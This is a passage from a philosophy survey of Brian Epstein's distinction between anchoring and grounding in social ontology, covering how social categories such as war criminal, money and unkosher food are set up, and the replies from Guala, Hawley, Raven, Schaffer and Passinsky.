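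A similar split appears in debates about whether social things are products of the mind. In *Social Objects Without Intentions* (2013), Epstein contrasts Searle with Lynne Baker, who holds that something is a boat only if its maker intended it to serve a certain function. Baker's view puts the intention among the grounds, whereas Searle puts attitudes among the anchors. Cowrie-shell money is an extreme case of attitudes being separate from the grounds. People collected the shells without minting or marking them, so the only ground for a shell's being money is that it comes from the right species of snail. Attitudes, if they play any role, help set up that condition.

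Whether anchor individualism is true depends partly on what counts as a fact about individuals. Hume's regularities and Hart's practices go beyond the inner life of any one person, so an anchor individualist who accepts either theory has to count them as facts about individuals. The philosopher Daniel Little accepts this in *What is anchor individualism?*, because practices and rules still depend on what individual people think and do. That seems right for practices, but it doesn't obviously extend to the physical surroundings that Epstein lists among possible anchors. In *Brian Epstein's radical metaphysics*, Little also doubts that Epstein's new distinctions will help anyone explain strikes or failing schools. Epstein defends them mainly by arguing that they remove confusions, but a sociologist could avoid those confusions without adopting his terms.

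### One glue or many?

Guala directs his complaint about types and tokens at Epstein's pluralism. In *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, he likes the examples in the essay on glue but finds no convincing general case for pluralism there either.

Guala applies the terms "type" and "token" to whole institutions. He calls the dollar, with its particular place and history, a token of the type *money*, much as some biologists treat a species as one long-lived individual. He argues that dollars and Roman sesterces are money for the same reason, which is that they serve as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account. On his view, the fact that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues dollars and the fact that Roman emperors minted sesterces explain what makes something a dollar or a sestertius, not what makes it money.

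He then proposes one account of anchoring for each level. Causal mechanisms hold a type such as money together by making its functions occur together. For example, a currency that quickly loses its value is not much use for trade, because buying and selling take time. A token such as the dollar holds together because its conditions help people predict and coordinate one another's behaviour. If people could no longer use the fact that the Bureau printed a note to predict whether a shopkeeper would take it, that condition would stop influencing what they do.

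Epstein rejects this use of "token". He says the dollar is a type, even though its conditions mention a particular institution. On Guala's usage, a banknote would be part of a single scattered object made up of all dollars. Epstein agrees that a single category cannot have several incompatible sets of conditions, but says he never claimed otherwise. Money, the dollar and the euro are three categories, each with its own conditions. Epstein seems to have the better argument here, since Guala could make all his points about money and currencies in terms of more and less general types.

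Epstein and Guala still disagree about whether the conditions for different categories have different kinds of anchors. Epstein offers marriage as a counterexample to Guala's model. Guala thinks that marriage institutions everywhere solve one coordination problem, concerning procreation, education, economic cooperation and emotional support, but Epstein doubts that they all solve the same problem. He allows that the model may fit the choice between driving on the left and on the right, but thinks that most institutions are more tied to their local history.

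Guala's best argument for a single account is that people use all these categories to predict behaviour. Even "war criminal", whose main purpose seems to be to condemn and deter, let people predict that Mladić would hide and not visit New York. But Epstein had already distinguished what a category is for from what sets it up. Aldino, pocket books and italics might all be useful for prediction and still have different anchors. Guala's theory requires usefulness for prediction to be part of what anchors a category, but his examples may show only that it is a reason people keep the category. However, Epstein admits that he did not argue for pluralism in the book, and three examples from the history of printing give little support to a claim about the whole social world.

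Mattia Gallotti, the other commentator in the same exchange, had the opposite worry. According to Epstein, Gallotti thought that *The Ant Trap* ruled out a role for collective attitudes in anchoring and ignored recent cognitive science about them. Epstein answers that they may well help anchor some categories. He denies only that they are the sole anchors, and suspects that some categories are anchored without any collective attitudes.

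### What knowledge of anchors is good for

Knowing what kind of fact anchors a social category helps a researcher look for the right evidence of its grounding conditions. Someone who wants to know whether a food is kosher can consult legal texts and authorities, but would learn more about what Americans consider unfit to eat by watching what they buy and serve.

Epstein's account of group intentions is a less obvious example. He suggests that the role these intentions play in a group's practical activity helps to anchor their conditions. People organise groups partly to spare the members from having to keep everything in mind, so we should expect some of the grounds of a group's intentions to be outside its members' heads. Many theorists assume instead that facts about the members' minds fully ground what a board of directors, for example, intends. Epstein's account gives us a reason to look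 for other grounds, though it doesn't prove that any particular board's intentions have them.

Anchors also matter for criticism. Suppose a village lets only the descendants of its founders use the common pasture, because everyone believes the cattle will fall ill otherwise. On Hume's theory, the shared belief that this rule benefits them all helps anchor the right to graze by making descent a condition for it, and that belief is false. A critic who only checked the family trees would miss this error, since the people with grazing rights really are descendants of the founders. Exposing the error doesn't show that the rule is useless, because limiting the number of cattle might protect the grass, but the villagers would need that reason or another to keep it.

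False beliefs can also contribute less directly to a social category. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 counted people as white only if they had no trace of non-white ancestry, apart from a small allowance for Native American descent. Many of its supporters believed that racial mixing caused biological decline. The enactment was an anchor for the category, and the false belief was perhaps only a cause of the enactment. Refuting the belief would not have shown that a registrar had misapplied the Act to anyone, but it would have removed a main reason for having the category in law.

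## Can a social category apply where nobody has set it up?

The registrars who applied Virginia's Racial Integrity Act sorted people in the society that had made the category. But people also apply social categories to societies that had no part in making them. A sociologist can look for classes in a place with no word for class, and a historian can ask whether an ancient ruler was a war criminal. Epstein bases on this practice his main argument for treating anchoring as a separate relation.

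Epstein's central example is Genghis Khan, who ordered the slaughter of the people of Nishapur, a city in Persia, in 1221. Epstein puts the number of dead at over a million. There were no treaties on war crimes for centuries afterwards, but he says that Genghis was a war criminal because the laws and practices that set up the category made it apply to the past as well as the future. They also made it apply everywhere, so citizens of a country that never signed the Geneva Conventions can be war criminals too.

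Epstein argues against *conjunctivism*, the view that the anchors of a social fact are among its grounds. On this view, the atrocities Mladić ordered are only partial grounds of his being a war criminal. The full grounds also include the treaties, trials and customs that set up the category.

Epstein himself points out that the historical Genghis does not refute conjunctivism, because a fact can have grounds at other times. The footprint's grounds lie in the past, but grounds can also lie in the future. The fact that the first President of the United States was born in 1732 depends partly on an election in 1789. A conjunctivist can likewise say that the Geneva Conventions partly ground the fact that Genghis was a war criminal, though they came seven centuries after Nishapur.

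### A world that ends in 1500

To rule out this answer, Epstein imagines a possible world just like ours except that it ends in 1500. Genghis orders the slaughter of Nishapur there too, and Epstein judges that he is a war criminal in that world. Later treaties can't ground this fact, because that world has none.

Epstein then adds a brother, Chuck, who does not exist in the actual world but commits similar atrocities in another world that ends in 1500. He says Chuck makes the point sharper. One reason is that Genghis is actually a war criminal, so we might be applying our verdict on the real Genghis to the imagined one, which we can't do with Chuck because he has no actual record.

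The step from other times to other worlds matters because grounding is factive, meaning that the grounds of a fact must hold in the same world as the fact. The Geneva Conventions do not exist in Chuck's world, so they cannot help ground the fact that he is a war criminal there. If he is one anyway, something else must fully ground that fact, and the obvious candidate is what he did.

The general thesis behind these examples is *universality*. Suppose that the actual facts A₁, …, Aₙ anchor the grounding conditions for being a K. Then:

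Something can be a K in a possible world where A₁, …, Aₙ do not hold, and where no substitute anchors hold either.

The clause about substitutes excludes worlds where people set up the same category by other means, such as by a treaty signed in a different city. In such a world, a conjunctivist could count the local treaty among the grounds. Epstein calls a category that satisfies universality a "universal tool" because once people have set it up, they can use it to describe any situation.

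### The argument in four premises

Epstein later set out the argument in more detail, using Mladić as the example:

1. Facts about state practice, past cases, the Rome Statute (the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court) and so on help to explain, non-causally, the fact that Mladić is a war criminal.
2. There is a possible world in which Mladić is a war criminal although none of those facts holds, and no substitutes for them hold.
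3. The fact that Mladić is a war criminal is a non-modal fact, meaning that it is not about what is possible or necessary, or about what goes on in other worlds.
4. If a non-modal fact has grounds at all, some collection of non-modal facts fully grounds it.

In the world described in the second premise, the fact that Mladić is a war criminal is not a basic feature of reality, so it has grounds. Since it is a non-modal fact, it has full grounds that are also non-modal, and because grounding is factive, these grounds hold in that world. The anchors don't hold there, so they are not among the grounds. Yet they still help to explain why Mladić is a war criminal. There must therefore be a kind of non-causal explanation other than grounding, which Epstein calls anchoring.

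The restriction to non-modal facts blocks a possible conjunctivist reply. Even in a world without treaties, it is true that *in the actual world* there are treaties on war crimes, and a conjunctivist could try to use this fact as a ground. But it is a modal fact, and according to the last premise, Mladić's being a war criminal has full grounds without it. Epstein could have made the stronger claim that every fact has all its grounds in its own world, but he says he chose the weaker claim to avoid controversies about how modal facts are grounded.

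We can easily accept that the anchors help explain why the actual Mladić is a war criminal, since his trial depended on them at every stage. But the argument also needs them to help explain why he is a war criminal in the imagined world. Someone could object that what he did there explains this completely, and that our treaties explain only how we came to have the category. Epstein would answer that this leaves out why such deeds make anyone a war criminal. Jonathan Schaffer, who accepts universality, has two replies: one denies that the anchors help explain the fact, and the other denies that the fact is non-modal.

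### Two contexts instead of one

If Epstein is right, we make two choices when we describe a possible situation in social terms. We choose a *context of anchoring*, the situation whose laws, practices or attitudes set up the category, and a *context of obtaining*, the situation to which we apply it. Suppose a society has only one rule of war, which forbids fighting on holy days, and its members call anyone who breaks it a "war criminal". The table shows the result of applying our category of war criminal and theirs to two worlds that end in 1500, before anyone in them has set up either category.

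| Context of anchoring | Genghis slaughters Nishapur but never fights on a holy day | Genghis spares Nishapur, commits no atrocities, and fights on a holy day |
|---|---|---|
| Our treaties, trials and customs | War criminal | Not a war criminal |
| The society with the holy-day rule | Not a "war criminal" in their sense | "War criminal" in their sense |

Moving along a row changes what Genghis does but not the conditions, and moving down a column does the reverse. Strictly, the two rows concern different categories with the same name, since Epstein holds that different anchors set up a different category. For the same reason, he says that we do not change the conditions for being a barista when we look for baristas in ancient Egypt instead of Italy.

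Some social categories apply only at certain times or places. According to Epstein, the anchors of insider trading set up the category in 1934 to apply only from then on, so someone who traded on inside information in 1933 is not an insider trader, though someone who did so in 1935 is.

Epstein says that the trader of 1933 does not count as an insider trader because the anchors put a time limit into the conditions, which this trader fails to meet. Another possible explanation is that the anchors did not exist yet. Both explanations fit the dates equally well. To tell them apart, we have to imagine someone who trades on inside information in 1935 in a world where nobody passed such a law. He is an insider trader if the condition is simply a date, but not if the condition is that a law of this kind is in force, in which case the law's being in force is one of the grounds. Epstein can allow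 either, since he says that some social categories have conditions that are specific to certain worlds. The example of war criminals has to show only that some categories do not have such conditions.

### Hawley's two ways of looking at the past

Hawley finds it strange that Epstein treats other times differently from other worlds. In a passage she quotes from *The Ant Trap*, he says that we do not deny that social facts hold at "other times and possibilities" merely because the anchors are missing there. She replies that we sometimes do deny it. In some contexts, she argues, it makes no sense to ask whether the Roman emperor Caligula was a war criminal, unless we mean whether he broke whatever laws of war existed in his day.

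She connects this with a distinction from anthropology. An *emic* description of a culture uses the culture's own categories, while an *etic* description uses categories from outside it, often the anthropologist's own. Many historians think imposing modern categories on people in the past is anachronistic and explains nothing. Historians and sociologists of science often insist on "actors' categories", the concepts available to the scientists they study.

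This is good advice for explaining behaviour, since a law Caligula had never heard of can't have influenced him. But the category may still apply to him. A recession can ruin a merchant who has no concept of a recession, and a historian who ignored it would understand his ruin less well.

In Hawley's other example, humanity has died out. She says Billy will then no longer be a dollar, even if the paper survives and the Bureau did print it, because the grounds will still exist but the anchors will not. This example supports her view better than Caligula does, because few people would insist that a note is still a dollar after everyone has died.

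Epstein leaves open whether being a dollar depends partly on serving as money. If it does, he can give another explanation. Without people, Billy would no longer serve as money, so it would fail to meet one of the conditions for being a dollar.

Hawley concludes that when we think about other times, we can either hold our present anchors fixed and ask who meets the conditions they set up, or use the anchors that existed at the time. She adds that we can also vary the anchors and the grounds independently when we think counterfactually. She does not think any of this counts against conjunctivism.

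Epstein describes her position differently in his two replies. In the reply addressed to her, he says that they agree about Genghis and Chuck and that she has missed what follows. In a footnote to his reply to Schaffer, he says that she rejects universality. Neither description quite fits what she wrote. She accepts both a way of speaking on which Caligula can be a war criminal and one on which he cannot. She never discusses a world that ends in 1500, or whether grounding reaches across worlds, which is the step Epstein relies on. She understandably treated times and possibilities alike, since the passage she was answering mentions them together.

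She also discusses a problem that Epstein had raised for his own view. Billy would not have been a dollar if the Bureau had not printed it, or if people had never accepted that notes from the Bureau are dollars. Changing an anchor seems to have the same effect as changing a ground, which is what a conjunctivist would expect. To deal with this, Epstein proposed a special modal logic with a separate place for the frame principles in force.

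Although Hawley is defending conjunctivism, she argues that Epstein doesn't need this machinery. She returns to her example of the rabbit. It would not have hopped into the shrubbery if there had been no predator, and it would not have hopped there if its parts had not moved there. The predator is a cause of the hop and the movement of the parts is its ground, even though the two sentences have the same form. Likewise, the two sentences about Billy don't show that anchors are grounds.

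Hawley recommends that Epstein drop the distinction between grounding and anchoring, which she regards as inessential to his project. Some of his work is compatible with this advice. Ludwig reports that in the 2025 survey *Social Ontology*, Epstein is "officially agnostic" about conjunctivism, though he has argued elsewhere that it is false.

### Are there war criminals in a world without the law?

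A conjunctivist can avoid the argument by denying universality. On this view, nobody in the world that ends in 1500 is a war criminal, however many people he kills. Chuck did terrible things, which would have made him a war criminal if anyone there had set up the category, but nobody did. This position is consistent and fits the legal maxim that there is no crime without a law.

Epstein replies that we routinely apply "war criminal" to other possible situations. We can ask whether Hitler would have been a war criminal if he had been raised differently. A political scientist might use a rational choice model to ask what incentives would have reduced war crimes in Syria. These questions make sense, but they are weak evidence for universality, because testing that thesis requires considering a world without the anchors. The political scientist is thinking about worlds where Syria's rulers face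 different incentives but the Geneva Conventions still exist.

The sentence "Without any laws of war, there would have been more war crimes" is more ordinary and gives better evidence. It sounds true, or at least like something one could argue about. If universality is false for war crimes, the sentence is absurd, since without those laws or any substitute there would have been no war crimes at all. It would also follow that governments could abolish war crimes overnight by repealing everything that forbids them. This reasoning is correct for some categories. A town that abolishes its parking rules does get rid of its parking offences, presumably because an offence requires a rule in force where the car is. But governments don't seem able to get rid of war crimes in the same way.

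A defender of conjunctivism can answer that "war crime" has two senses, one naming a legal offence and the other describing certain horrors, whatever the law says about them. The sentence about more war crimes would then use the descriptive sense, while conjunctivism would hold for the legal offence. "Insider trading" may also have two senses, since it seems natural to say that insider trading was once legal, although on Epstein's account nobody was an insider trader before 1934. If this is right, the example of Genghis persuades us partly because we read "war crime" in its descriptive sense.

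In another example, which does not involve crime, Epstein imagines a colony of pigs in a world that never had people. He says that those pigs are unkosher, though their world has no rabbis, believers or food customs. (If a divine command set up the category, we have to imagine that it is missing too.) He also thinks that a world inhabited only by dogs is full of food that is taboo in the United States, since Americans refuse to eat dogs.

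It is odd to call the dogs food when there is nobody to eat them, but it is hard to deny that the pigs are unkosher. Jewish law classifies animals by kind, and these are pigs. A sceptic will say that they are unkosher only *by the standards of Jewish law*, so the standards are part of the fact after all. On Epstein's simpler view, our standards determine which category we are asking about, and the pigs belong to it just by being pigs.

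### Does universality require a second relation?

Raven (2024), in *Etic Theorizing Unanchored*, grants for the sake of argument that Genghis would have been a war criminal even if nobody had enacted the Geneva Conventions, but he denies that this requires a new relation. He suspects that the argument for one is persuasive because it is framed in terms of possible worlds, which makes it seem as though a treaty signed in our world has to affect what is true in another.

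He restates the case without possible worlds. Suppose that the enactment of the Conventions grounds a rule about what it takes to be a war criminal. The enactment and the rule are both actual. Now suppose that nobody had enacted the Conventions and Genghis had still given the order. His order would then have partially grounded his being a war criminal, and both the order and what it grounds belong to the same imagined situation. So neither claim requires something actual to ground something merely possible.

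This leaves the question of how the rule can apply where nobody set it up. Raven borrows an answer from the debate about whether Socrates might never have existed. On one view, a proposition about Socrates can exist only if Socrates does. A world without him would then not contain the proposition that he doesn't exist, so the proposition cannot be true *in* that world. But we have the proposition, and when we compare it with that world from outside, we find that it is true *at* that world. In the same way, the rule about war criminals could be true at a world where nobody can state it. We can call Genghis a war criminal even though people in that world could not say what we mean by that.

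This account concedes to Epstein that in the imagined situation the Conventions are not among the grounds of Genghis's being a war criminal, because they don't exist there. Raven disagrees about the relation between the Conventions and the rule, which he thinks could be ordinary grounding. Hawley had noticed that these are separate issues. One could deny that the frame principle is a ground of Billy's being a dollar and still say that our acceptance grounds the frame principle. So even if all its premises are true, the argument from other worlds may show only that anchors do not ground the social fact. Epstein needs a further reason to say that they do not ground the frame principle.

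Raven's account has a difficulty of its own, which he acknowledges. For the rule to apply in every possible situation, it has to be necessary. But the Conventions might never have existed, and then perhaps nothing would have made the rule necessary. Its necessity would itself be contingent. This conflicts with a standard principle of modal logic:

□P → □□P

According to one principle of modal logic, whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. Raven takes the failure of this principle as a sign that social rules have a distinctive kind of necessity. A similar problem arises for people who think that bachelors are necessarily unmarried only because of a convention. Their view may also lead to a contradiction, since one community's convention could make something necessary that another community's convention leaves contingent.

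Epstein's two contexts offer a way to avoid the contradiction. If the society with the holy-day rule has a different category from ours, the two rules are about different things, and both can be necessary. Which categories people set up is contingent. Epstein admits that one dimension of possibility would be nicer than two and that the standard model has been very successful, but he thinks it is too early in the study of metaphysical determination to give simplicity much weight.

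## Is anchoring really a kind of grounding?

Schaffer (2019), in *Anchoring as Grounding*, argues that Epstein has not found a second relation. Schaffer accepts that whether Mladić meets the conditions for being a war criminal is one question and what set up those conditions is another. But he thinks that both answers involve grounding. On his view, the treaties, trials and customs are among the grounds of Mladić's being a war criminal, which makes Schaffer a conjunctivist. (Epstein counts Searle as one too, but Searle links a thing to its status with "counts as" and not with grounding.)

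Schaffer also accepts universality, so he has to explain how there can be war criminals in a world without any of the treaties. He has two explanations, which he calls the definitions reply and the relations reply.

### The appeal of a single relation

Schaffer writes, in a line Epstein quotes, that anchoring "paddles, waddles, and quacks like a grounding relation". Epstein himself says that both relations are forms of non-causal determination and figure in metaphysical explanations. House fires and recessions have very different causes, but nobody concludes that there are two relations of causation. Similarly, someone who already believes in grounding will naturally suspect that anchoring is grounding by an unusual sort of fact.

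Schaffer had already argued that grounding helps clarify what social construction is, in a 2017 reply to Elizabeth Barnes and Mari Mikkola, who thought that frameworks like his were hostile to feminist metaphysics. On this approach, the claim that gender is socially constructed is a claim about what grounds facts about gender. Mikkola had imagined a revolution that abolishes money by destroying all the notes, while people still accept that notes of that kind count as money. Schaffer answered that she had left out some of the grounds, which must include political and institutional arrangements. If we treat war crimes the same way, the treaties are among the grounds, along with everything else the fact requires.

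The question is whether a single relation with the features philosophers ascribe to grounding can both make social facts hold and set up their conditions. Epstein grants that we could use "grounding" as a general term that covers anchoring too. But some of what philosophers have concluded about grounding, such as that it is factive, would be false of this broader relation, so the disagreement is not just about words.

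Schaffer also finds anchoring obscure, because it is "a sui generis relation known only to social ontology". Epstein replies that he discussed only social facts in *The Ant Trap* to keep the book focused. He says that facts about gold, electrons and human beings also have grounding conditions, and that there are metaphysical reasons why these are real kinds with the conditions they have. He doesn't give an example of such a reason. For a law, we can point to votes and court decisions, but many philosophers would say that having 79 protons is just what it is for an atom to be gold, and that nothing made it so.

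Even if anchoring is found everywhere, a theory with two basic relations is less simple than a theory with one. In another paper, Schaffer argues that only fundamental entities count against a theory's simplicity. If the same is true of relations, Epstein could avoid the objection by explaining anchoring in terms of something more basic. He does not claim to do this, and says only that anchoring is no more sui generis than grounding is. He admits that a distinction this far-reaching needs strong evidence, most of which comes from the argument about other worlds.

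### What crosses from one world to another

Schaffer restates that argument using the term "exporting". A relation exports across times if facts about one time can help to determine facts about another, and it exports across places or possibilities if it does the same for them. In his version, the argument goes:

1. Anchoring exports across times, places and possibilities.
2. If anchoring is grounding, it does not export across times, places and possibilities.
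3. Therefore, anchoring is not grounding.

Epstein objects that grounding obviously does export across times and places, for example from elections across the country to the President's address at the Capitol.

He also finds the notion of exporting too loose. For example, the fact that any two bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses grounds the fact that the earth and the sun do. This is unproblematic, even though the first fact is about the whole universe and the second is about two bodies in it. Epstein and Schaffer disagree about the narrower question of whether a fact like Genghis's being a war criminal in another world ever needs facts about the actual world among its grounds.

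Accepting the definitions reply means rejecting Epstein's premise that the treaties help to explain why anyone is a war criminal, and accepting the relations reply means rejecting his premise that this is a non-modal fact.

### The definitions reply

Suppose a hiking club decides to call any hill over 600 metres a "big hill". A 700-metre hill in a world without people is a big hill in the club's sense. It is a big hill just because of its height, and the club's decision explains only why we can describe it in those words. We don't need a new metaphysical relation to understand how the decision applies to a world where the club does not exist.

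Schaffer suggests that "war criminal" works this way. The treaties introduced the term with a stipulative definition, which makes it *analytic*, or true by virtue of meaning, that anyone who does such-and-such is a war criminal. So if Hitler had committed his crimes in a world without the Geneva Conventions, he would still have been a war criminal, because he would have satisfied our definition. The Conventions are part of the term's *metasemantics*, the explanation of why it means what it does. David Chalmers defended the same view in discussions with Epstein and Schaffer, and Kit Fine arrived at a version of it independently.

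Epstein traces the idea to John Locke, who distinguished real kinds from nominal ones. We usually have to discover the essential properties of a real kind by investigation. The essential properties of a nominal kind come from our own ideas or definitions, and we can typically know them without investigation. Philosophers later argued about whether pencils and carburettors are real or nominal kinds.

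The definitions reply would preserve Schaffer's claim that there is only one metaphysical relation. But it would do so by removing the treaties from the grounds of the fact that someone is a war criminal, where conjunctivism had put them.

### Did anyone stipulate what a war criminal is?

Epstein's first answer is that nobody stipulated a definition of war crimes. Article 8 of the Rome Statute appears to define them, but Article 21 sets out principles for deriving the law from sources other than written statutes. Epstein thinks the two articles would contradict each other if Article 8 gave a stipulative definition. The definition in the statute is only one anchor among many, and some of the others are customs that may be unknown until someone investigates them.

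This does show that "war criminal" is unlike "big hill". (It is less clear whether the two articles would contradict each other, since a legislature can define a term and leave the courts to fill the gaps.) But words can get their meanings without stipulation. Nobody stipulated what "chair" means, so lexicographers have to study how people use the word. Schaffer could drop the claim about stipulation and say that treaties, customs and court decisions together settle what "war criminal" refers to. The term would then need as much research as Epstein says, but the research would still be about its meaning.

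The philosopher Dan López de Sa raised with Epstein a broader version of this idea, which covers any way of introducing a word or other representation, such as pointing to examples. Epstein responds that pointing may work only if there is already something suitable to point to. He calls the category of war criminal a "reference magnet", meaning that the word attaches to it because it is already there as a good candidate. If the practices of states and courts had to set up that candidate first, then anchoring comes before meaning and the broader version supports Epstein.

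Whether the treaties and trials had to set up the property of being a war criminal depends on how many properties there are. On a generous view, every way of sorting things corresponds to a property, even if no one has ever sorted them that way. A property that all and only actual war criminals have would then have existed before anyone wrote a treaty, along with countless slightly different ones. The treaties and trials would have picked out one of these properties and made it important, but would not have needed to create it. On a less generous view, most of these supposed properties are not real categories, and something has to explain why this one is. Epstein takes the second view when he asks what makes a category a "real kind". Schaffer could take the first view and hold that anchoring explains only why people care about the category.

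### A category without a name

Epstein's second answer is meant to work against any version of the definitions reply. If a category can apply in other worlds only through words or other representations, then a category that nobody has represented should not apply there. He thinks food taboos in the United States are a counterexample.

Americans do not eat cats, dogs, most insects, certain rodents, some kinds of offal or human corpses. They had no word for this group, so Epstein calls it "un-American food". It differs from unkosher food because it includes certain grasshoppers that are kosher and leaves out pigs, which are unkosher. An anthropologist could find out by fieldwork exactly what the group includes. Epstein points out that it existed long before he named it and before anthropologists had the idea of a cultural taboo.

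He then imagines a world that contains only human corpses, and says it is full of food that is both unkosher and un-American. On the definitions reply, as he understands it, the world would have contained plenty of unkosher food but no un-American food, because only the first category had a name. Anthropologists who treat the two taboos as similar would be badly mistaken about one of them. This is strange, since the taboos seem to differ only in whether somebody had named them.

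But Schaffer does not have to accept this consequence. The hill in the empty world was 700 metres high before the club existed, and once we have the club's term we can truly say that it was a big hill all along. Similarly, once Epstein has given us "un-American food", we can apply it to the world of corpses, to the past and to anything else. Before he introduced the term, nobody could *say* that the corpses were un-American food. On the definitions reply, we need the words to describe other worlds in this way, but whether a food belongs to the group does not have to depend on them.

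The example still poses a difficulty for Schaffer. Crickets are in the group and shrimp are not because of what Americans do and feel, not because Epstein coined a word. Americans did and felt these things before the word existed, so their practices cannot originally have contributed to the meaning of a word. One could reply that the practices only made a certain way of sorting food matter in American life, and that the word later picked out that way of sorting. This will satisfy someone with a generous view of properties, but not Epstein. The taboos therefore bring us back to the same disagreement, though they do show that the semantic explanation cannot be complete if it mentions only words.

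### Passinsky's objection

Schaffer himself has come to doubt the definitions reply, but for another reason. Asya Passinsky pointed out that, on Schaffer's view, a kind is socially constructed only if its anchors are part of the metaphysical explanation of its instances. If "war criminal" is a matter of definition, its anchors explain only what the term means, so the kind is not socially constructed. Because social kinds are routinely universal, the same would be true of gender, race and every legal kind, which are the standard examples of social construction. Schaffer's 2017 paper was about how grounding helps us understand social construction.

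Schaffer could loosen his account and say that a kind is socially constructed whenever social practices settle what the word for it applies to. But then big hills would be socially constructed, and perhaps everything else we have a word for. He could instead use the definitions reply only for crimes and treat gender and race some other way. But he would need a reason to treat them differently, and universality seems to hold for all of them. According to Epstein, Schaffer no longer thinks the definitions reply is the best approach, and he seems right about that. Someone who doesn't share his account of social construction could still defend the reply.

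### The relations reply

Whether someone is an adult depends on the local law. A 19-year-old is an adult under a law that sets the age at 18 but not under one that sets it at 21. The sentence "She is an adult" mentions only the person, but a full statement of the fact would also mention a law.

Schaffer proposes that all social properties are like this. Being a war criminal seems to be a property of a person, but it is really a relation between a person and a rule. The fact that Mladić is a war criminal has this form:

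War-criminal(Mladić, the actual rule for war criminals in the United States in 2019)

The rule may come from a different time, place or world than the person. When we say that Genghis is a war criminal in a world that ends in 1500, we are relating him to our own rule. As Raven explains the view, the order to slaughter Nishapur only partially grounds Genghis's being a war criminal, while the order and the rule together fully ground it.

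To show that relations can connect different worlds, Schaffer uses the property of being taller than Schaffer. Robert Wadlow, one of the tallest people ever recorded, died in 1940, but he has this property partly because of Schaffer's height in 2019. Schaffer says that Hagrid, the giant gamekeeper in the Harry Potter books, has it too. If so, a fact about Schaffer's height in the actual world helps to ground a fact about somebody in another world.

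### Hidden rules and comparisons between worlds

Epstein finds it implausible that so many ordinary properties contain a hidden rule. Whether something is a lamp, for example, may depend on its history, because perhaps someone must have made it to produce light. But being a lamp doesn't seem to be a relation between the object and a set of standards. The same goes for being a statue, an auction, a peasant or a stock option. Epstein says that all of these things are products of social practices, but that it doesn't follow that the practices are part of what it is to be a lamp or an auction.

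Schaffer is used to this kind of objection. He has argued that "tasty" depends on context and that knowledge and causation have hidden terms. On his view, a person knows that one thing is true *rather than another*, even when the sentence doesn't mention an alternative. He also thinks that semantics works better with explicit variables. A philosopher who accepts all this will not object to one more hidden term. For anyone who doesn't, the proposal is more convincing for some social properties than for others, although it is supposed to cover them all. "A war criminal by whose standards?" is a sensible question, while "a lamp by whose standards?" usually is not.

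The comparison with height is also weaker than it looks. We would normally say that Wadlow *was* taller than Schaffer *is*, not that he *is* taller. Epstein takes this to mean that Wadlow's height at some past time was greater than Schaffer's height now. Comparisons with people who don't actually exist are more difficult. Suppose Alice exists only in some other world, and we say that she is taller than Schaffer. We could mean that she would be taller than he actually is if she existed here, that he would be shorter than her if he existed in her world, or that her height there exceeds his height here. Epstein thinks Schaffer's use of a fictional character hides this problem and adds the difficulties of fiction.

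Epstein allows that we can compare heights between worlds, as in "She could have been taller than she is". But that sentence marks the two worlds with "could have been" and "is". Epstein doubts that any simple predicate, a single term like "lamp", involves another world without such words, though some, such as "footprint" and "President", do involve other times. If he is right, social terms would be the only simple terms that work as Schaffer says. Schaffer could accept that they are unusual, but then his examples about height no longer make the proposal seem routine.

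### Where is the rule?

The relations reply also seems to conflict with factivity, since a fact in Genghis's world would have a ground that holds only in ours. Epstein mentions this problem but does not rely on it. Schaffer could avoid it by taking the ground to be the modal fact that *in the actual world* there is such a rule. If being a war criminal is implicitly a modal matter, it can have a modal ground.

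Another way to avoid the conflict is to treat the rule as an abstract object, like a number. The rule that anyone who orders a massacre in war is a war criminal would then exist in every world, though it would be in force only in some. Genghis could be related to it without anything crossing between worlds. But our treaties would not help to ground that relation. They would explain only why we use that rule rather than another when we call someone a war criminal. This is very close to the definitions reply, which also leaves the treaties out of the grounds.

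So Schaffer needs the treaties to make the rule, and he needs facts about the rule to be relevant in worlds without treaties. The modal version meets both needs. But it also makes Genghis's being a war criminal in a world that ends in 1500 depend partly on what happened in Geneva in another world. On Epstein's view, the grounds of the fact don't include events in another world, though he too says that the anchors in our world help explain the fact.

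### Which rule applies?

Epstein's remaining objection is that Schaffer has not said which rule is relevant in which situation. Sometimes we apply our own rule to another society. Perhaps we should switch to that society's rule if it has one, or to a neighbouring society's if it doesn't. Epstein calls this switching "jumpy shiftiness" and says that real social properties don't have it.

Schaffer has a good answer here. Words like "adult" and "local" depend on context, and people manage to use them without an algorithm for choosing the relevant law or place. The speaker's purpose usually makes clear which one is meant. Hawley's example of Caligula suggests that we do sometimes switch to the standards of the society we are describing. Epstein also has to allow for this, and he does so by letting us choose a different context of anchoring, but he has no algorithm for that choice either.

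For Epstein, someone who changes the context of anchoring is asking about a different property, whereas for Schaffer they are asking about the same relation and a different rule. This gives Schaffer a small advantage when two societies use similar words. He can say that we and the society with the holy-day rule apply the same relation to different rules, which explains why it seems natural to translate their word as "war criminal". Epstein can say only that the two categories resemble each other or have similar roles. That may be enough, but he would have to say which resemblances matter.

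### Another place for the social facts

Later work considers other ways to explain social facts using only grounding. Griffith, in *Social Construction and Grounding*, analyses social construction as a kind of grounding and defends this analysis against objections by Barnes, Mikkola and Wilson. He credits Epstein with first applying grounding explicitly to social construction. Baysan (2024), in *Social constructs and how not to ground them*, critically examines the trend of applying grounding to social construction and the hope that it will reveal deep truths about identities such as race and gender.

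Passinsky (2025), in *Social construction and meta-ground*, thinks that grounding is the right tool but that earlier accounts used it badly. She proposes that socially constructed facts are special because of the *means* of their construction. The Bureau's printing grounds Billy's being a dollar, and this grounding fact may have grounds of its own, which are the *meta-grounds* of Billy's being a dollar. On her account, a fact is socially constructed when its meta-grounds include a suitable "connective" social fact.

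This would help with Passinsky's objection to Schaffer. A kind could be socially constructed even if social practices are not among the grounds for membership in it, because they could be among the meta-grounds instead. This resembles Epstein's picture, in which the anchors explain why the printing makes Billy a dollar, but it uses only one relation, grounding.

Universality causes trouble here too. In the world that ends in 1500, the slaughter of Nishapur grounds the fact that Genghis is a war criminal. If that connection is itself partly grounded in our treaties, factivity requires the treaties to exist in that world, but they don't. Raven's distinction between truth *in* a world and truth *at* a world offers one possible solution, since a rule grounded in our treaties could be true at that world.

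Raven then asks what the treaties would ground. "2 is prime" is necessarily true, but its necessity is a further fact, expressed by "Necessarily, 2 is prime." Likewise, the enactment of the Geneva Conventions might ground either the rule about war criminals or the further fact that the rule is necessary. The people who wrote the Conventions hardly meant to create a necessity, though universality requires one.

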